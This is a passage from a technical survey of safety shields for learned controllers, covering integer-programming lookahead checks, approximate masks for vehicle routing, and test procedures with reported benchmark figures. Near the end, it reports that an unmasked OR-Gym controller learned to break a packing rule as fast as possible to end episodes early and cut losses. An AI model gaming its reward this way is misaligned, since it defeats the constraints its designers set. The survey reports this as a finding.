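The solver searched for a short path that would still follow the rules if the robot ran well ahead of schedule, so a check that stopped at the first valid plan could be faster. A check that uses waypoints can also reject a task that the robot could complete. In a fourth task, the program had no solution with fewer than 23 waypoints, so a check limited to 20 would have rejected it. Le and colleagues run their planner before the robot sets off and use a faster controller to follow the path.

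#### Learning where to branch

Machine learning can speed up the solver. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Aware Machine Learning for Accelerating MILP-Based Motion Planning*, trained a neural network to choose which variables Gurobi should branch on first. For each new program, the method draws 50 random sets of eight variables from those with fractional values in the LP relaxation. The network ranks the sets, using what each variable stands for in the plan as well as the numbers in the program, and Gurobi gives priority to the top-ranked set. Gurobi still has to close every branch, so its answers and guarantees are unaffected.

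They trained the network on 200 programs of each type and tested it on 100 others, using 2.4 GHz Xeon processors and a limit of 900 seconds:

| Type of problem | Whole-number variables | Constraints | Mean time, standard Gurobi | Mean time, learned branching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One robot, several targets | 2,801 | 4,605 | 162.5 s | 129.9 s |
| One robot, random disturbances | 3,060 | 15,201 | 228.3 s | 195.5 s |
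| Team of robots | 11,172 | 22,960 | 59.5 s | 47.4 s |

Again, the largest programs were the quickest to solve. For one robot with several targets, standard Gurobi solved half the programs within 77.5 seconds, but a few slow ones raised the mean to more than twice that.

The network helped most with the slow programs, which are the ones a shield needs solved faster. In the same group, Gurobi solved three quarters of the programs within 128 seconds instead of 178, while the time for the fastest quarter hardly changed. Choosing branching priorities at random reduced the mean solving time by 11% in this group but increased it by 56% for the robot with random disturbances, so a method that works on one type of program may fail on another.

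A saving of 14% to 20% does not make these programs fast enough for a moving robot. Cai and colleagues, like Le and colleagues, measured the time to find the best plan and prove it optimal, which is more than a feasibility check requires.

#### A test without time steps

Malik (2026), in *A Geometric Decision Procedure for STL Feasibility and Repair*, a separate work from the power-grid study, avoids searching for a plan. It converts each time requirement into a distance at the starting point and then compares distances. For a time T, the distance is

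μ(T) = (c(1 − β)T)^(1/(1 − β)),

where c and β are constants that describe how quickly the robot is assumed to approach or drift from a boundary. A robot that has to reach a region within T seconds may start up to μ(T) outside it. A robot that has to stay in a region for T seconds must start at least μ(T) inside it.

In Malik's example, a robot has to reach a region within two seconds and then stay there for eight. It starts 5 metres short of the region in one direction and 7 metres short in the other. With c = 0.6 and β = 0.2, μ(2) is 0.95 metres and μ(8) is 5.38 metres. The larger shortfall determines the result, which is −7 + 0.95 − 5.38 = −11.43. This is negative, so the test rejects the task. The rejection is correct, since the robot can travel at most 3.5 metres in two seconds.

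The test can also reject easy tasks. A robot standing still 3 metres inside the region can stay there for eight seconds by not moving, but the test rejects this task because it requires 5.38 metres. In one of Malik's experiments, the test rejected 394 of the 895 feasible starting states (44%) and accepted none of the 105 infeasible ones.

Malik compared the geometric method with an integer-programming procedure on an Intel i7-14700 computer, using Gurobi and a time limit of 120 seconds. For a simulated drone, the integer-programming procedure took 4.45 seconds and the geometric method took 0.26 ms, which is about 17,000 times faster. Both times include working out which deadline to change when the task is infeasible, so the ratio is not a comparison of feasibility checks alone.

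The integer program grew with the length of the task and the number of time steps per second. With ten steps per second, the integer-programming procedure took 3.4 seconds for a ten-second task and 40 seconds for a 50-second task. It did not finish for tasks of 100 seconds or more. The geometric procedure took less than 0.3 ms for a task of 1,000 seconds. In another experiment with more complicated rules, 87 of the 90 integer-programming runs did not finish. In 45 of those, the solver was still working on the original feasibility question, so diagnosis and repair alone did not cause the long times.

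In one case the procedure took only 165 ms, closer to the time a plain check would take, because the integer program accepted the original task and there was nothing to repair. But the acceptance was wrong. The plan obeyed the rules at every time step but broke one in between, because the program tested the robot's position only ten times a second. Of the 30 integer-programming runs that finished in these experiments, 26 produced plans with such a violation. Some violations were tiny, such as 4 millimetres, and a designer could prevent those by tightening every limit by a small margin. Using fewer time steps to speed up the program makes the problem worse. The workshop avoids this problem because nothing changes within a slot.

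The geometric test can still save time without making the check less exact. The shield can run it first and solve the integer program only for actions the test rejects. In Malik's experiment, this would have avoided a solve for 501 of the 895 feasible states. The test's acceptances are reliable only if the robot's low-level controller can meet the assumptions behind the formula. Malik built a low-level controller for one task and confirmed that it met them.

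### Many small programs

A check can be slow even if each program is easy, because it may have to solve many of them. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, study learned controllers that can't observe the true state directly. One example is an aircraft that steers along a taxiway using a camera and a neural network that sometimes misjudges the aircraft's position. The shield has to decide whether an action is safe without knowing exactly where the aircraft is.

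They compared five shields around a controller trained by deep Q-learning, a neural-network form of Q-learning:

| Shield | How it treats the hidden state | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Uses only the latest observation | microseconds |
| Single belief | Updates one probability for each state | microseconds |
| Support-based | Tracks which states are possible, with results computed in advance | microseconds |
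| Sampling | Tracks up to 500 sets of probabilities | milliseconds to under a second |
| Envelope | Bounds every set of probabilities that fits the data | slower still, by two to five orders of magnitude |

The envelope shield is slow because it solves so many linear programs, which have no whole-number variables. After each observation, it solves at least two for each state, one for the upper limit on the state's probability and one for the lower. That is at least 32 programs for the taxiing aircraft, whose model has 16 states. A refuelling problem with 344 states would need at least 688, each with well over a thousand variables. Scarbro and Mangal could run the envelope shield on their problems with 16 and 50 states, but not on those with 82 and 344.

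The extra time reduced the number of failures. At the settings with the fewest failures, the aircraft left the safe area in 25.5% of runs with the envelope shield and 35.5% with the single-belief shield. However, the envelope shield blocked every available action in 21.5% of runs, compared with 15.5% for the single-belief shield.

The support-based shield runs fast because it does its calculation in advance. On the refuelling problem, however, that calculation was too large to complete. For the aircraft, it found no starting point from which safety was certain, and the shield blocked almost every run from the first step.

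### Which control rates are realistic

When decisions are minutes apart, as in loading a ship, dispatching freight trains or planning a workshop's next slot, an integer programming solver has time to search extensively. Programs of the size that Cai and colleagues tested can often be solved within a few minutes, and the controller can use a stored plan when they can't. The ship study showed that a program with many scenarios can be too slow even at this pace.

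When decisions are seconds apart, the program has to be small or have a strong relaxation. Adaptive tests work at this pace, and Luteberget's SAT method answered every railway benchmark within 0.19 seconds. The robot-planning programs mostly took far longer, so a designer can't assume that a program with a few thousand variables will be solved in time.

None of the integer programs timed in these studies was fast enough for a controller that acts ten or more times a second. The quickest took 165 ms, and such a controller has at most 100 ms. A program as small as the workshop's is far easier to solve than any of them and might well fit, but the designer has to time it on states that the controller actually reaches. A small sample is not enough because 100 solves without a late answer, like the robot's 100 trials without a slip, are still consistent with a failure rate of about 3.6%. At ten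 solves a second, that would be a late answer about every three seconds.

A machine that must act quickly can still use an integer program for its less frequent decisions. A warehouse robot may adjust its motors 100 times a second but choose its next delivery only once a minute. The lookahead check can test each choice of delivery, while a simpler safeguard, such as a braking-distance formula, runs with every motor adjustment.

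## Using a cheaper approximate check

An approximate check replaces the integer program with a test that is faster but sometimes wrong. A false acceptance lets the controller make a choice that leaves no feasible future, while a false rejection only removes one of its options. Knowing which of these errors a check can make is therefore more useful than knowing its overall error rate.

### Which errors each approximation makes

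A necessary condition is a property that every completable state has, such as enough bench places for the unfinished jobs. A state that fails this test is a dead end, but a state that passes may be one too. The bench test accepts all eight immediately valid choices in slot 1, including the two that lead to dead ends. Relaxations can also accept dead ends, as the LP relaxation with pairwise tool constraints does for D alone.

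A check can instead save time by searching only a restricted plan family, which is a set of plans of a certain form. Suppose the workshop's check considers only schedules that run the tool jobs in alphabetical order. In slot 1 it accepts A alone and A with D, and it falsely rejects the other four completable choices. It never accepts a dead end, because it accepts a choice only when it finds a witness plan.

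A learned predictor is a model trained on examples of completable states and dead ends. It can make both errors.

| Approximation | False acceptances | False rejections | Answer the shield can rely on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary condition or relaxation | possible | none | rejection |
| Restricted plan family | none | possible | acceptance |
| Learned predictor | possible | possible | neither |

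If a check's only errors are false rejections, the guarantee still holds for the whole episode, because every accepted action is completable and the shield can follow the stored plan when the check rejects everything else. With the alphabetical rule, the workshop finishes every day's work, though the controller can decide only when to run D. The shield needs the plan itself, so if a test accepts an action without producing a plan, as Malik's geometric test does, the shield has nothing to follow if the test later rejects every action.

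If a check's only errors are false acceptances, it never blocks a completable action, but it cannot keep the controller out of dead ends. The stored plan also becomes useless once the controller takes a falsely accepted action. After the controller runs D alone, the plan to run A and D, then B, then C no longer fits the remaining slots, and neither does any other plan. If the check later rejects every action, the state is certainly a dead end, but the controller is already in it.

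A learned predictor preserves neither guarantee. A neural network can still be part of a reliable check if it produces a complete plan instead of a yes-or-no answer. The shield substitutes the plan into the constraints, and if the plan satisfies them all, the state is completable. The check's only possible error is to reject a completable state because the network didn't find a plan for it.

### Single-vehicle routing with time windows

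The most thoroughly measured approximations come from neural networks that plan single-vehicle routes with time windows, where computing exact masks is NP-hard. Li and colleagues also avoid integer programs, because solving time grows exponentially as constraints become more numerous and complex.

The number of checks is another reason to avoid exact ones. These networks typically build eight routes for each of 10,000 test problems. A route with 100 stops has 100 candidates for the first stop, 99 for the second and so on, or 5,050 in all. Testing every candidate would therefore take 404 million checks, or about 94 days on one processor at an assumed 20 ms each. This reason is weaker for a shield, which guards one vehicle and has to test only the stops that the controller proposes.

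The studies measure failure as both the share of all generated routes that break a constraint and the share of problems for which no generated route is feasible. They also report the gap, which is how much longer the feasible routes are than those of a strong conventional solver.

#### Look-ahead features

Chen, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Ahead to Avoid Being Late*, trained a network to imitate routes produced by LKH-3, a conventional routing solver. All the recorded routes were valid, so the network had no examples of choices that made the vehicle late. Their method, MUSLA, adds this information to the network's input:

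1. For each possible next stop, it assumes that the vehicle goes there.
2. It calculates when the vehicle could then arrive at each remaining stop.
3. It gives the network the number of stops that would be late and the greatest delay.
4. For the five most promising candidates, it adds one more stop and repeats the calculation.

These numbers are only inputs, so the network can still choose a stop that makes another one late. Chen and colleagues tested each part of the method on 1,000 problems with 50 stops:

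| Network | Infeasible routes, medium set | Infeasible routes, hard set | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No look-ahead | 50.3% | 55.6% | 1.4 s |
| One step | 11.8% | 24.5% | 1.6 s |
| Two steps (MUSLA) | 8.2% | 18.9% | 7.6 s |
| MUSLA with several clock settings | 0.1% | 3.1% | 46 s |

The last version gives the network a time later than the actual one, which makes the network more cautious. It tries several of these offsets and keeps the best valid route. With 100 stops, it still failed on 31.9% of the hard problems.

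On the medium set, one step of look-ahead reduced the number of infeasible routes but increased the total lateness more than fivefold. Average delay is a poor measure of a check on hard constraints, because a route one minute late fails just as much as one an hour late.

#### Preventive masks

The preventive mask that Bi and colleagues introduced in 2024 uses a similar calculation. It excludes a candidate stop if going there would make the vehicle late to any remaining stop, even if it drove straight to that remaining stop next.

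A feasible future requires that each remaining stop can be reached on time by going there directly, as long as a detour is never faster than the direct route. If a stop would be late even when visited next, no order of the remaining stops can reach it sooner. A designer can ensure that detours are never faster by using the shortest travel time between each pair of stops.

The mask still accepts dead ends because it tests each remaining stop separately. Suppose the vehicle would reach a candidate stop at time 5, and the two other remaining stops both close at time 7. All three stops are two time units apart. The mask allows the candidate because the vehicle could reach either of the other stops at time 7, but the vehicle would then reach the last stop at time 9, after it closes.

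Bi and colleagues combined the mask with a training penalty for late stops. They also trained a second network output to predict the mask, which replaced the calculation during most of the training. With 100 stops, this made training 5.8 times faster. They tested the networks on 10,000 problems of each type:

| Problems | Method | Infeasible routes | Problems with no feasible route | Gap | Time |
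|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, 50 stops | Penalty only | 14.9% | 3.8% | 5.2% | 13 s |
| | With mask | 4.5% | 0.9% | 2.9% | 15 s |
| | With mask and predictor | 3.8% | 0.7% | 3.3% | 15 s |
| Hard, 50 stops | Penalty only | 39.3% | 35.3% | 1.6% | 13 s |
| | With mask | 5.5% | 2.7% | 0.2% | 15 s |
| | With mask and predictor | 6.8% | 3.1% | 0.3% | 15 s |
| Hard, 100 stops | Penalty only | 100% | 100% | – | 21 s |
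| | With mask | 31.5% | 16.3% | 0.4% | 48 s |
| | With mask and predictor | 13.2% | 6.5% | 0.3% | 48 s |

Without the penalty or the mask, the same network produced no feasible routes. The versions with and without the predictor took equally long on the test problems, which suggests that both calculated the mask there. If so, the results show the effect of training with a predictor but don't measure how reliable the predictor would be as a check.

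Overall accuracy can be a misleading measure of the predictor. In the hard problems, the mask excluded up to 20 candidates for every one it allowed. At that ratio, a predictor that excluded everything would be right about 95% of the time but would block every completable choice. Before Bi and colleagues gave the rarer answers more weight in training, the predictor got all of them wrong on some sets, and every route was infeasible. They later selected versions of the predictor by their accuracy on allowed candidates alone.

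Looking one stop further helped only a little. On the hard problems with 100 stops, the share of infeasible routes fell from 31.5% to 26.9%, while the total time rose from 48 seconds to 35 minutes.

A controller trained with a check may perform badly without it. On the medium problems with 50 stops, a network trained with the mask produced infeasible routes 4.5% of the time with the mask on and 76.9% with it off. A network trained with only the penalty did so 14.9% of the time. The first network had evidently come to depend on the mask, as Könighofer and colleagues found with shields in the game of Snake.

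### Going back from a dead end

LMask, the method of Li and colleagues, begins with an approximate mask and corrects it when the network reaches a dead end:

1. Calculate a quick mask for the current partial route. By default, this is the preventive mask.
2. If it allows any stops, let the network choose one and continue.
3. If it allows none, go back one stop, exclude the choice that led to the dead end, and choose again.
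4. After a fixed number of steps back, allow every unvisited stop, so that the route is complete even if it breaks a time window.

In the earlier four-stop example, the network may choose v3 after v1. The route then can't reach v2 in time, so the search returns to v1, excludes v3 and chooses v2 instead. Li and colleagues call the mask lazy because it excludes such choices only after the search has tried them and failed.

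If the search can go back any number of steps, every route it produces is provably feasible whenever the problem has a solution, and the network can still produce any feasible route. The proof requires that the quick mask's only errors be false acceptances. A false acceptance slows the search, which has to return from a dead end, but a false rejection could remove the only feasible route. Because an unlimited search can take exponential time, the tests limited the number of steps back, so the proof does not cover their results.

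The network also receives the number of corrections made at the current stop and whether the limit has been reached. Without these inputs, it could not tell a first visit to a partial route from a return after a failure.

Li and colleagues compared LMask with the preventive masks, using eight routes per problem. The table also includes the earlier problem of a cargo ship with load limits at ports. All the problems have 100 stops, and the times are for the whole test set:

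| Problems | Method | Infeasible routes | Problems with no feasible route | Gap | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time windows, medium | Preventive mask | 4.35% | 0.39% | 4.79% | 29 s |
| | With predictor | 3.46% | 0.03% | 5.76% | 31 s |
| | LMask | 0.05% | 0.00% | 4.23% | 18 s |
| Time windows, hard | Preventive mask | 31.74% | 16.68% | 0.37% | 28 s |
| | With predictor | 13.59% | 6.60% | 0.32% | 31 s |
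| | LMask | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.21% | 18 s |
| Ship, hard | Preventive mask | 29.34% | 21.65% | 12.87% | 20 s |
| | With predictor | 13.51% | 8.43% | 12.53% | 23 s |
| | LMask | 0.80% | 0.26% | 4.34% | 15 s |

PyVRP, the conventional solver used to calculate the gaps for time windows, took 4.3 hours on each of those sets. With 50 stops, LMask found a feasible route for every time-window problem in 6 or 7 seconds per set.

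Backtracking was a better use of time than looking further ahead. On the hard problems with 100 stops, allowing 100 more backtracking steps added only about two seconds to the total time, and the first few steps removed most of the failures. Extending the preventive mask to look one more stop ahead made it about ten times slower and brought little improvement.

Sorting the ports gives an exact mask for the ship problems, so they did not need an approximation. That mask would have prevented every failure in the last three rows. In the tests by Bi and colleagues, even a simple rule that always visited the port with the lowest limit produced only feasible routes, though these were about two and a half times as long as LKH-3's. A network with an exact mask could choose shorter routes and still meet every limit.

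### Repairing complete routes

Construct-and-refine, which Bi and colleagues published in 2026, lets the network finish a route that breaks time windows and then repairs it. One part of the network builds several different routes, and another makes 5 to 20 changes to the best of them, such as reconnecting the stops in a different order. The score adds the length of the route, the total lateness and the number of late stops. If a repair improves a route, the result becomes a training example for the part that builds routes.

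Bi and colleagues argue that masks can be too restrictive, in addition to the computation that exact masks require. In a routing problem for several vehicles with capacity, duration and time limits, the mask excluded more than 60% of stops. Replacing it with penalties during training improved the average result for 100 stops from 7.0% worse than a conventional solver's to 1.6% better. An exact mask cannot exclude a feasible route, so the mask's disadvantage probably comes from how the network learns.

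They tested the method on 10,000 hard problems with time windows:

| Stops | Method | Problems with no feasible route | Gap | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Preventive mask | 2.67% | 0.177% | 7 s |
| | Mask and 5 repair steps | 0.02% | 0.010% | 17 s |
| | Mask and 20 repair steps | 0.00% | 0.005% | 52 s |
| | LKH-3 | 0.12% | reference | 7 hours |
| 100 | Preventive mask | 6.96% | 1.223% | 32 s |
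| | Mask and 5 repair steps | 0.10% | 0.315% | 58 s |
| | Mask and 20 repair steps | 0.02% | 0.146% | 2.4 min |
| | LKH-3 | 0.13% | reference | 1.4 days |

The average LKH-3 route with 100 stops was about 9% shorter here than in the LMask study, so the two studies used different problems, and we can't tell from their failure rates which method is better.

Extra computing time explains only part of the improvement. Given 4.7 minutes to generate more routes, the network with the preventive mask still failed on 4.47% of the problems with 100 stops. Training this network and the repair network together also mattered, because adding a separately trained repair network lowered the failure rate on problems with 50 stops only from 2.67% to 2.59%.

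Failure rates can rise sharply when the test problems differ from the training problems. A network with the preventive mask failed on 4.6% of problems with tight time windows after training on similar problems, but on 31.4% after training on wider windows. Construct-and-refine, also trained on wider windows, failed on 3.5%.

### Once the vehicle has left

Neither backtracking nor route repair can undo a stop the vehicle has already made. Repair can still reorder the remaining stops, but it fails if no order is feasible.

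The low failure rates above therefore don't measure how often a vehicle that decides its next stop on the road would falsely accept a stop. They are more informative about using these networks to check a proposed stop before the vehicle moves. A shield could add the stop to the route so far, use LMask or construct-and-refine to complete the route, and accept the stop only if the completed route met every time window.

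LMask found a feasible route for every hard time-window problem, so all of them could be completed from the start. A network's false rejection rate from that starting state is therefore the percentage of problems on which it found no feasible route. On problems with 100 stops, this rate was 16.68% for the preventive mask and zero for LMask. The rates could differ for half-finished routes, especially after unusual choices by the controller, so a designer would have to measure them again.

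### A robot that looks ahead after an alarm

*A Safe Action Is Not Enough*, an October 2026 study by Nguyen and colleagues, is about a robot that acts immediately and cannot undo a move. Its controller is a vision-language-action policy, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The policy stays fixed, and a separate program may replace the action it chooses.

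Nguyen and colleagues call an action a "safe dead end" if it passes the local safety check but leaves this policy no chance of completing the task safely. They measure what remains possible with the feasible-future mass. For an action a after the observations h, it is

Z(h, a) = E[ 1(safe completion) · exp(βR − λC) ],

where the average covers everything that could happen if the fixed policy continued. The term 1(safe completion) is 1 if the robot completes the task within its safety limit and 0 otherwise. R is the future reward, C is the future safety cost, and β and λ set their weights. If both weights are zero, Z is the probability of safe completion.

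For the workshop controller that leaves the tool idle in slot 2 on nine days out of ten, Z with zero weights is at most 0.1 after A and D, and zero after D alone. If the controller left the tool idle every day, Z would be zero after A and D too, so a shield that required a positive Z would wrongly reject A and D.

The ideal score for an action is the logarithm of its probability under the policy, plus its immediate reward and minus its immediate cost, both weighted, plus log Z. A safe dead end therefore scores minus infinity. Calculating Z would require simulating many futures for each action, so the practical method, VICS-G, uses a rough substitute:

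1. The policy proposes an action.
2. An alarm goes off if the action repeats one that failed or was linked to a collision, breaks an explicit prohibition, or fails a check on ending the task.
3. If there is no alarm, the robot carries out the proposal.
4. Otherwise, VICS-G filters and ranks the policy's 12 most likely actions and the original proposal. The ranking combines their probability, their predicted local safety and a term based on recent events.
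5. The best action replaces the proposal if it passes a final check. If it doesn't, or if no candidate is left, the robot carries out the proposal.

The alarm can miss a dead end because it depends mainly on signs of trouble that have already appeared. A safe dead end passes the local check, and when the policy first proposes it, there may be no earlier failure to repeat. In that case, VICS-G does not compare it with the alternatives. In the workshop, D alone on the first morning would not trigger the alarm. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this in their analysis, where the loss from keeping the policy's action can be infinite. Their limit on the loss applies only when VICS-G replaces that action, and it requires further assumptions about the scores.

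They tested VICS-G in simulated homes on three tasks: picking up an object, finding an object and fetching one. Each task had a policy trained mainly for performance and one also trained for safety, which gave six settings with 160 to 200 episodes each:

| Task and policy | Success, policy alone | Success with VICS-G | Reduction in safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up, standard | 89.4% | 89.4% | 1.9% |
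| Pick up, safety-trained | 92.5% | 93.1% | 14.1% |
| Find, standard | 78.0% | 75.5% | 57.5% |
| Find, safety-trained | 85.0% | 85.0% | 23.7% |
| Fetch, standard | 48.8% | 51.2% | 28.4% |
| Fetch, safety-trained | 57.0% | 55.8% | 13.3% |

The success rate stayed within 2.5 percentage points of the original policy's. A comparison method that ranked actions by probability and local safety reduced the safety cost more, by 36% to 88%, but its success rate fell by 3.5 to 20.3 points. Its episodes were shorter, so some of the reduction in safety cost may come from episodes ending before the task was done.

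Much of VICS-G's benefit may come from interrupting repeated failures. Removing only the term for future possibilities increased violations in five of the six settings, but in the sixth, finding an object with the standard policy, it reduced violations and raised success by 3 points. About 10% of the episodes were also used to tune the method, which could make the results slightly optimistic.

A variant called VICS-R simulated four futures for each of up to three actions, at most once per episode. On the fetching task with the safety-trained policy, this raised the number of episodes completed without any safety cost from 48 to 52 out of 172. Four simulations are too few to recognise a dead end, because even if an action has a 30% chance of safe completion, all four will fail about 24% of the time.

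### Combining a cheap test with an exact one

A cheap test can save time without weakening the guarantee if the shield treats its answer as final only when that answer cannot be wrong. The exact check decides the rest:

1. **Apply a necessary condition.** If the proposed action fails, reject it. An infeasible LP relaxation is one such test.
2. **Look for a plan quickly.** Try a restricted plan family or a neural route builder. If the resulting plan satisfies every constraint, accept the action and store the plan.
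3. **Solve the integer program.** If it reaches the time limit, follow the stored plan.

A learned predictor can decide which plans to try first or in which order to test the controller's proposals, but it should not accept an action without an exact check. If it rejects an action without one, the episode remains safe as long as the shield has a stored plan, but the controller loses an option.

Even an imperfect plan can help the next solver find a feasible one. Bi and colleagues gave LKH-3 a short time limit on the hard problems with 100 stops, and it found no feasible route for 53.1% of them. When it started from the network's routes, it failed on only 0.21% in about the same time. LKH-3 does not prove that no feasible route exists, so a shield would still need an exact solver for the remaining cases.

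For example, suppose a controller makes 1,000 proposals, of which 900 are completable and 100 lead to dead ends. The necessary condition rejects 70 of the dead ends, and the plan search finds valid plans for 880 of the completable actions. The solver decides only the remaining 50 cases, and if it finishes in time, every answer is the same as with the exact check alone.

Suppose a learned alarm decides which proposals go to the solver, and it flags 95 of the 100 dead ends. The solver can reject those 95, but the controller carries out the other five without an exact check.

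## Testing the shield and comparing it with the alternatives

The guarantees of a lookahead check depend on the program having the right rules, the right state and a correct solver. A designer can test these conditions before the controller operates real equipment, then measure whether looking ahead was worth the effort.

### A test procedure

1. **Compare the check with brute force on small cases.** A short separate program tries every sequence of actions and applies the rules directly. The workshop has 16 possible sets of jobs for each of three slots, which gives 16³ = 4,096 sequences. Only 18 of them meet every rule, and they begin with exactly the six completable choices. The check should accept those six and reject the other ten.
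2. **Verify every witness plan with separate code.** The code steps through the plan and applies the original rules, not their linear forms. This is quick enough to do in operation as well as in testing.
3. **Replay logged episodes.** The check examines each action that an earlier controller or a human planner took.
4. **Delay or corrupt the state readings.** The shield should detect that a reading differs from the state its stored plan predicted.
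5. **Force time-outs.** The designer makes the solver report a time-out in 10%, 50% and finally 100% of decisions. Every episode should still satisfy the constraints, and at 100% the shield should carry out its first stored plan exactly.

Random small problems are useful for the first test, but most of them should be close to the limit, with four or five tool jobs for four slots. A faulty check will often still give the right answer when there are plenty of slots.

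Someone other than the program's author should write the brute-force test from the original rules, so that the two don't share mistakes. According to *Machine Learning for Scheduling Decision Systems* (2025), a review of learned scheduling, masks and similar methods cover only the constraints they encode. If the workshop's program and its test both read a list of tool jobs that omits C, both would accept D alone, because A and C could then share slot 2.

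Replaying logged episodes through the check can reveal both actions it wrongly rejects and actions it wrongly accepts. In a deterministic problem, the log of a successful episode is a witness plan, so any rejection is a false rejection. In a failed episode, the check should reject the action that made success impossible. If a log shows D in slot 1, A in slot 2 and B in slot 3, with C unfinished, the check should reject the first action. A first rejection in slot 3 would mean the check does not look far enough ahead. When events are uncertain, an episode can succeed by luck, so the replay should use the events that actually occurred.

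Wrong readings can also cause either error. Suppose the workshop has run A and D in slot 1. If the list of finished jobs arrives late, the program still has three tool jobs to fit into two slots and rejects everything. If a faulty sensor reports that B is done, the program accepts leaving slot 2 idle, after which B and C can't both finish.

Designers should test with several levels of error. *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (2025) tests controllers that have to keep an electrical load below a limit, varying both the noise in the load forecast and the strictness of a mask that restricts switching off. The controllers solved a considerable share of cases only with the stricter masks, and that share depended on the noise.

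If a learned predictor replaces the exact check, the designer can compare the two on the same states. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) recommends inspecting their disagreements before deployment and prioritizing accuracy on actions that are rarely valid. A predictor can score well overall and still make errors on those actions.

### Why a rejection is harder to verify

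If separate code verifies the plan behind every "feasible" answer, a solver error can't cause a false acceptance. An "infeasible" answer has no plan to check, so verifying it requires a proof. Unless the LP relaxation is infeasible, that proof needs a contradiction for every branch the solver closed, and there may be millions. If every infeasible program had a short proof, NP would equal coNP, which most computer scientists doubt.

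The designer can still test rejections indirectly by building problems around a known schedule. The test program first invents a complete schedule, then adds deadlines, conflicts and capacity limits that the schedule meets. The solver doesn't receive the schedule. Since the schedule solves the problem, any "infeasible" answer is an error. This works for problems far too large for brute force. A second solver provides another test, although two solvers can agree on a wrong answer if both receive the same faulty integer program.

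A rejection is harder to verify than an acceptance, but a wrong rejection is less dangerous because the shield can still follow its stored plan.

### Failures and their symptoms

| Failure | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Missing constraint | The controller breaks a rule although every action passed, or separate code finds violations in the solver's plans |
| Stale state | The observed state differs from the predicted one |
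| Rounding with a large constant | A plan fails after separate code rounds its yes-or-no variables to exactly 0 or 1 |
| Wrong end condition | The states match the predictions, but the program later becomes infeasible |
| Excessive blocking | The check rejects actions from successful logged episodes |
| Unusually slow instances | Time-outs cluster in similar states |

A missing constraint is the hardest of these to find, because the brute-force code and the plan verifier may omit it too. Alshiekh and colleagues say the main downside of their approach is that it needs some model of which actions are unsafe. Real operation can reveal a missing constraint, as it did in the house-battery trial when a circuit breaker tripped because the program ignored reactive power. Replaying failed episodes is a safer way to look for one. If the check accepts every action before a violation, and no unexpected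 event explains the violation, the program is probably missing a constraint.

To correct rounding errors, the shield rounds the whole-number variables, fixes them at those values and solves again for the continuous ones. In the furnace example, a value of one millionth becomes 0, so the furnace is off and its output must be 0. If demand then goes unmet, the original plan was invalid.

Suppose the horizon moves forward and the stored plan's next action fails even though the observed state matches the predicted one. The designer should then test whether a safe action exists in every state that satisfies the end condition.

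A shield can block too many actions because its constraint is too strict or because it relies on approximation. Könighofer and colleagues warn that imprecise safety calculations can make a shield too restrictive and keep a learner from finding its best policy. A high rejection rate alone doesn't prove that a shield is too restrictive, because most of the rejections may be correct if the controller is poor.

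The shield should save every state that causes a time-out so that the designer can solve it later without a time limit. The saved states may share a feature such as many identical jobs, which can make the solver search the same schedule repeatedly with those jobs swapped. Counting identical jobs instead of representing each one separately removes this duplication.

### A four-way comparison

Passing these tests shows that the check works, but not that it is worth having. For that, the designer can run four arrangements on the same problems:

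- The controller with no shield
- The controller with a one-step check
- The controller with the lookahead check
- The integer program alone, with an objective that matches the controller's reward

The difference between the second and third arrangements measures what lookahead adds, and the difference between the third and fourth measures what the learned controller adds.

In the workshop, a controller that prefers D alone fails without a shield and with a one-step check, but finishes with the lookahead check. The integer program also finishes without the controller, so there is no reason to keep the controller if the only goal is to finish.

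All four arrangements need the same starting states, random events, forecasts and time limits. The first three also need the same controller, preferably one trained without a shield, because a controller that depends on a check would make the check look more valuable than it is.

The designer should count the episodes with at least one violation and record how large each violation was. If no violations occur, it takes about 3,000 episodes to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one episode in 1,000 fails.

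After the runs, an exact check with no time limit covers every state that occurred and finds any dead ends. It identifies the step at which success became impossible, which may be long before a rule was broken.

**Interventions.** A count of rejected proposals needs a clear unit. In *Reinforcement learning on the EPRI AI-ccelerating Unit Commitment benchmark*, Pramita and O'Sullivan (2026) trained agents to choose which of 51 power plants to run in each of 72 hours. Without a mask, the simulator overrode 70 to 110 of an agent's requests per episode, which is only 2% to 3% of all plant-hours but about 1 to 1.5 overrides per hourly decision. *Follow the STARs* (2025) also measures how much a shield changes the probabilities of a controller's actions. In the workshop's slot 1, for example, a mask moves 0.70 of the probability away from the two choices that lead to dead ends.

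The average reward has to include failed episodes and penalise unmet requirements. One of Pramita and O'Sullivan's policies, trained only to imitate the integer program, appeared 0.9% cheaper than the optimum, but it left 1.4% of electricity demand unserved and did not meet demand in any of the 100 test cases.

**Slowest response.** This includes building the program, every solve and any switch to the stored plan.

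Pramita and O'Sullivan recommend comparing a learned scheduler with the optimal solution to the exact problem it faces. The published solutions to their benchmark use hydroelectric plants and storage, which their agents could not control, so even a perfect schedule for the agents' plants costs 9% more. They also recommend at least three separate training runs and a comparison with a simple rule. Their rule switches on the cheapest plants until capacity exceeds demand by a set margin. Its schedules cost 1.6% to 7% more than the optimum, while those of agents trained from scratch cost 39% to 64% more. However, the rule left some demand unserved in at least a third of the test cases.

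*OR-Gym* (2020), a library of operations research problems for reinforcement learning, comes close to the four-way comparison. In one problem, the controller packs virtual machines onto physical computers. The results are averages over 100 episodes:

| Method | Cost relative to the integer program |
|---|---|
| Learned controller, no mask | 2.37 |
| Simple packing rule | 1.27 |
| Learned controller with one-step mask | 1.16 |
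| Integer program alone | 1.00 |

Without a mask, the controller learned to break a packing rule as quickly as possible, because its early episodes all ended in violations anyway and ending sooner avoided further losses. The one-step mask prevented this, but the comparison has no lookahead check, so it can't show whether the remaining 16% came from dead ends or from poor packing. Malik's power-grid study likewise tested a policy with no shield and with a one-step shield, but not with a longer lookahead.

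### Indirect evidence for looking ahead

A limited search of preprints found no published test of an exact integer-program lookahead that checks a neural controller's choices. Such a test may exist, perhaps in research on safety filters for systems with both continuous and yes-or-no decisions. For now, the case for the full method rests on its proofs and on experiments with related methods.

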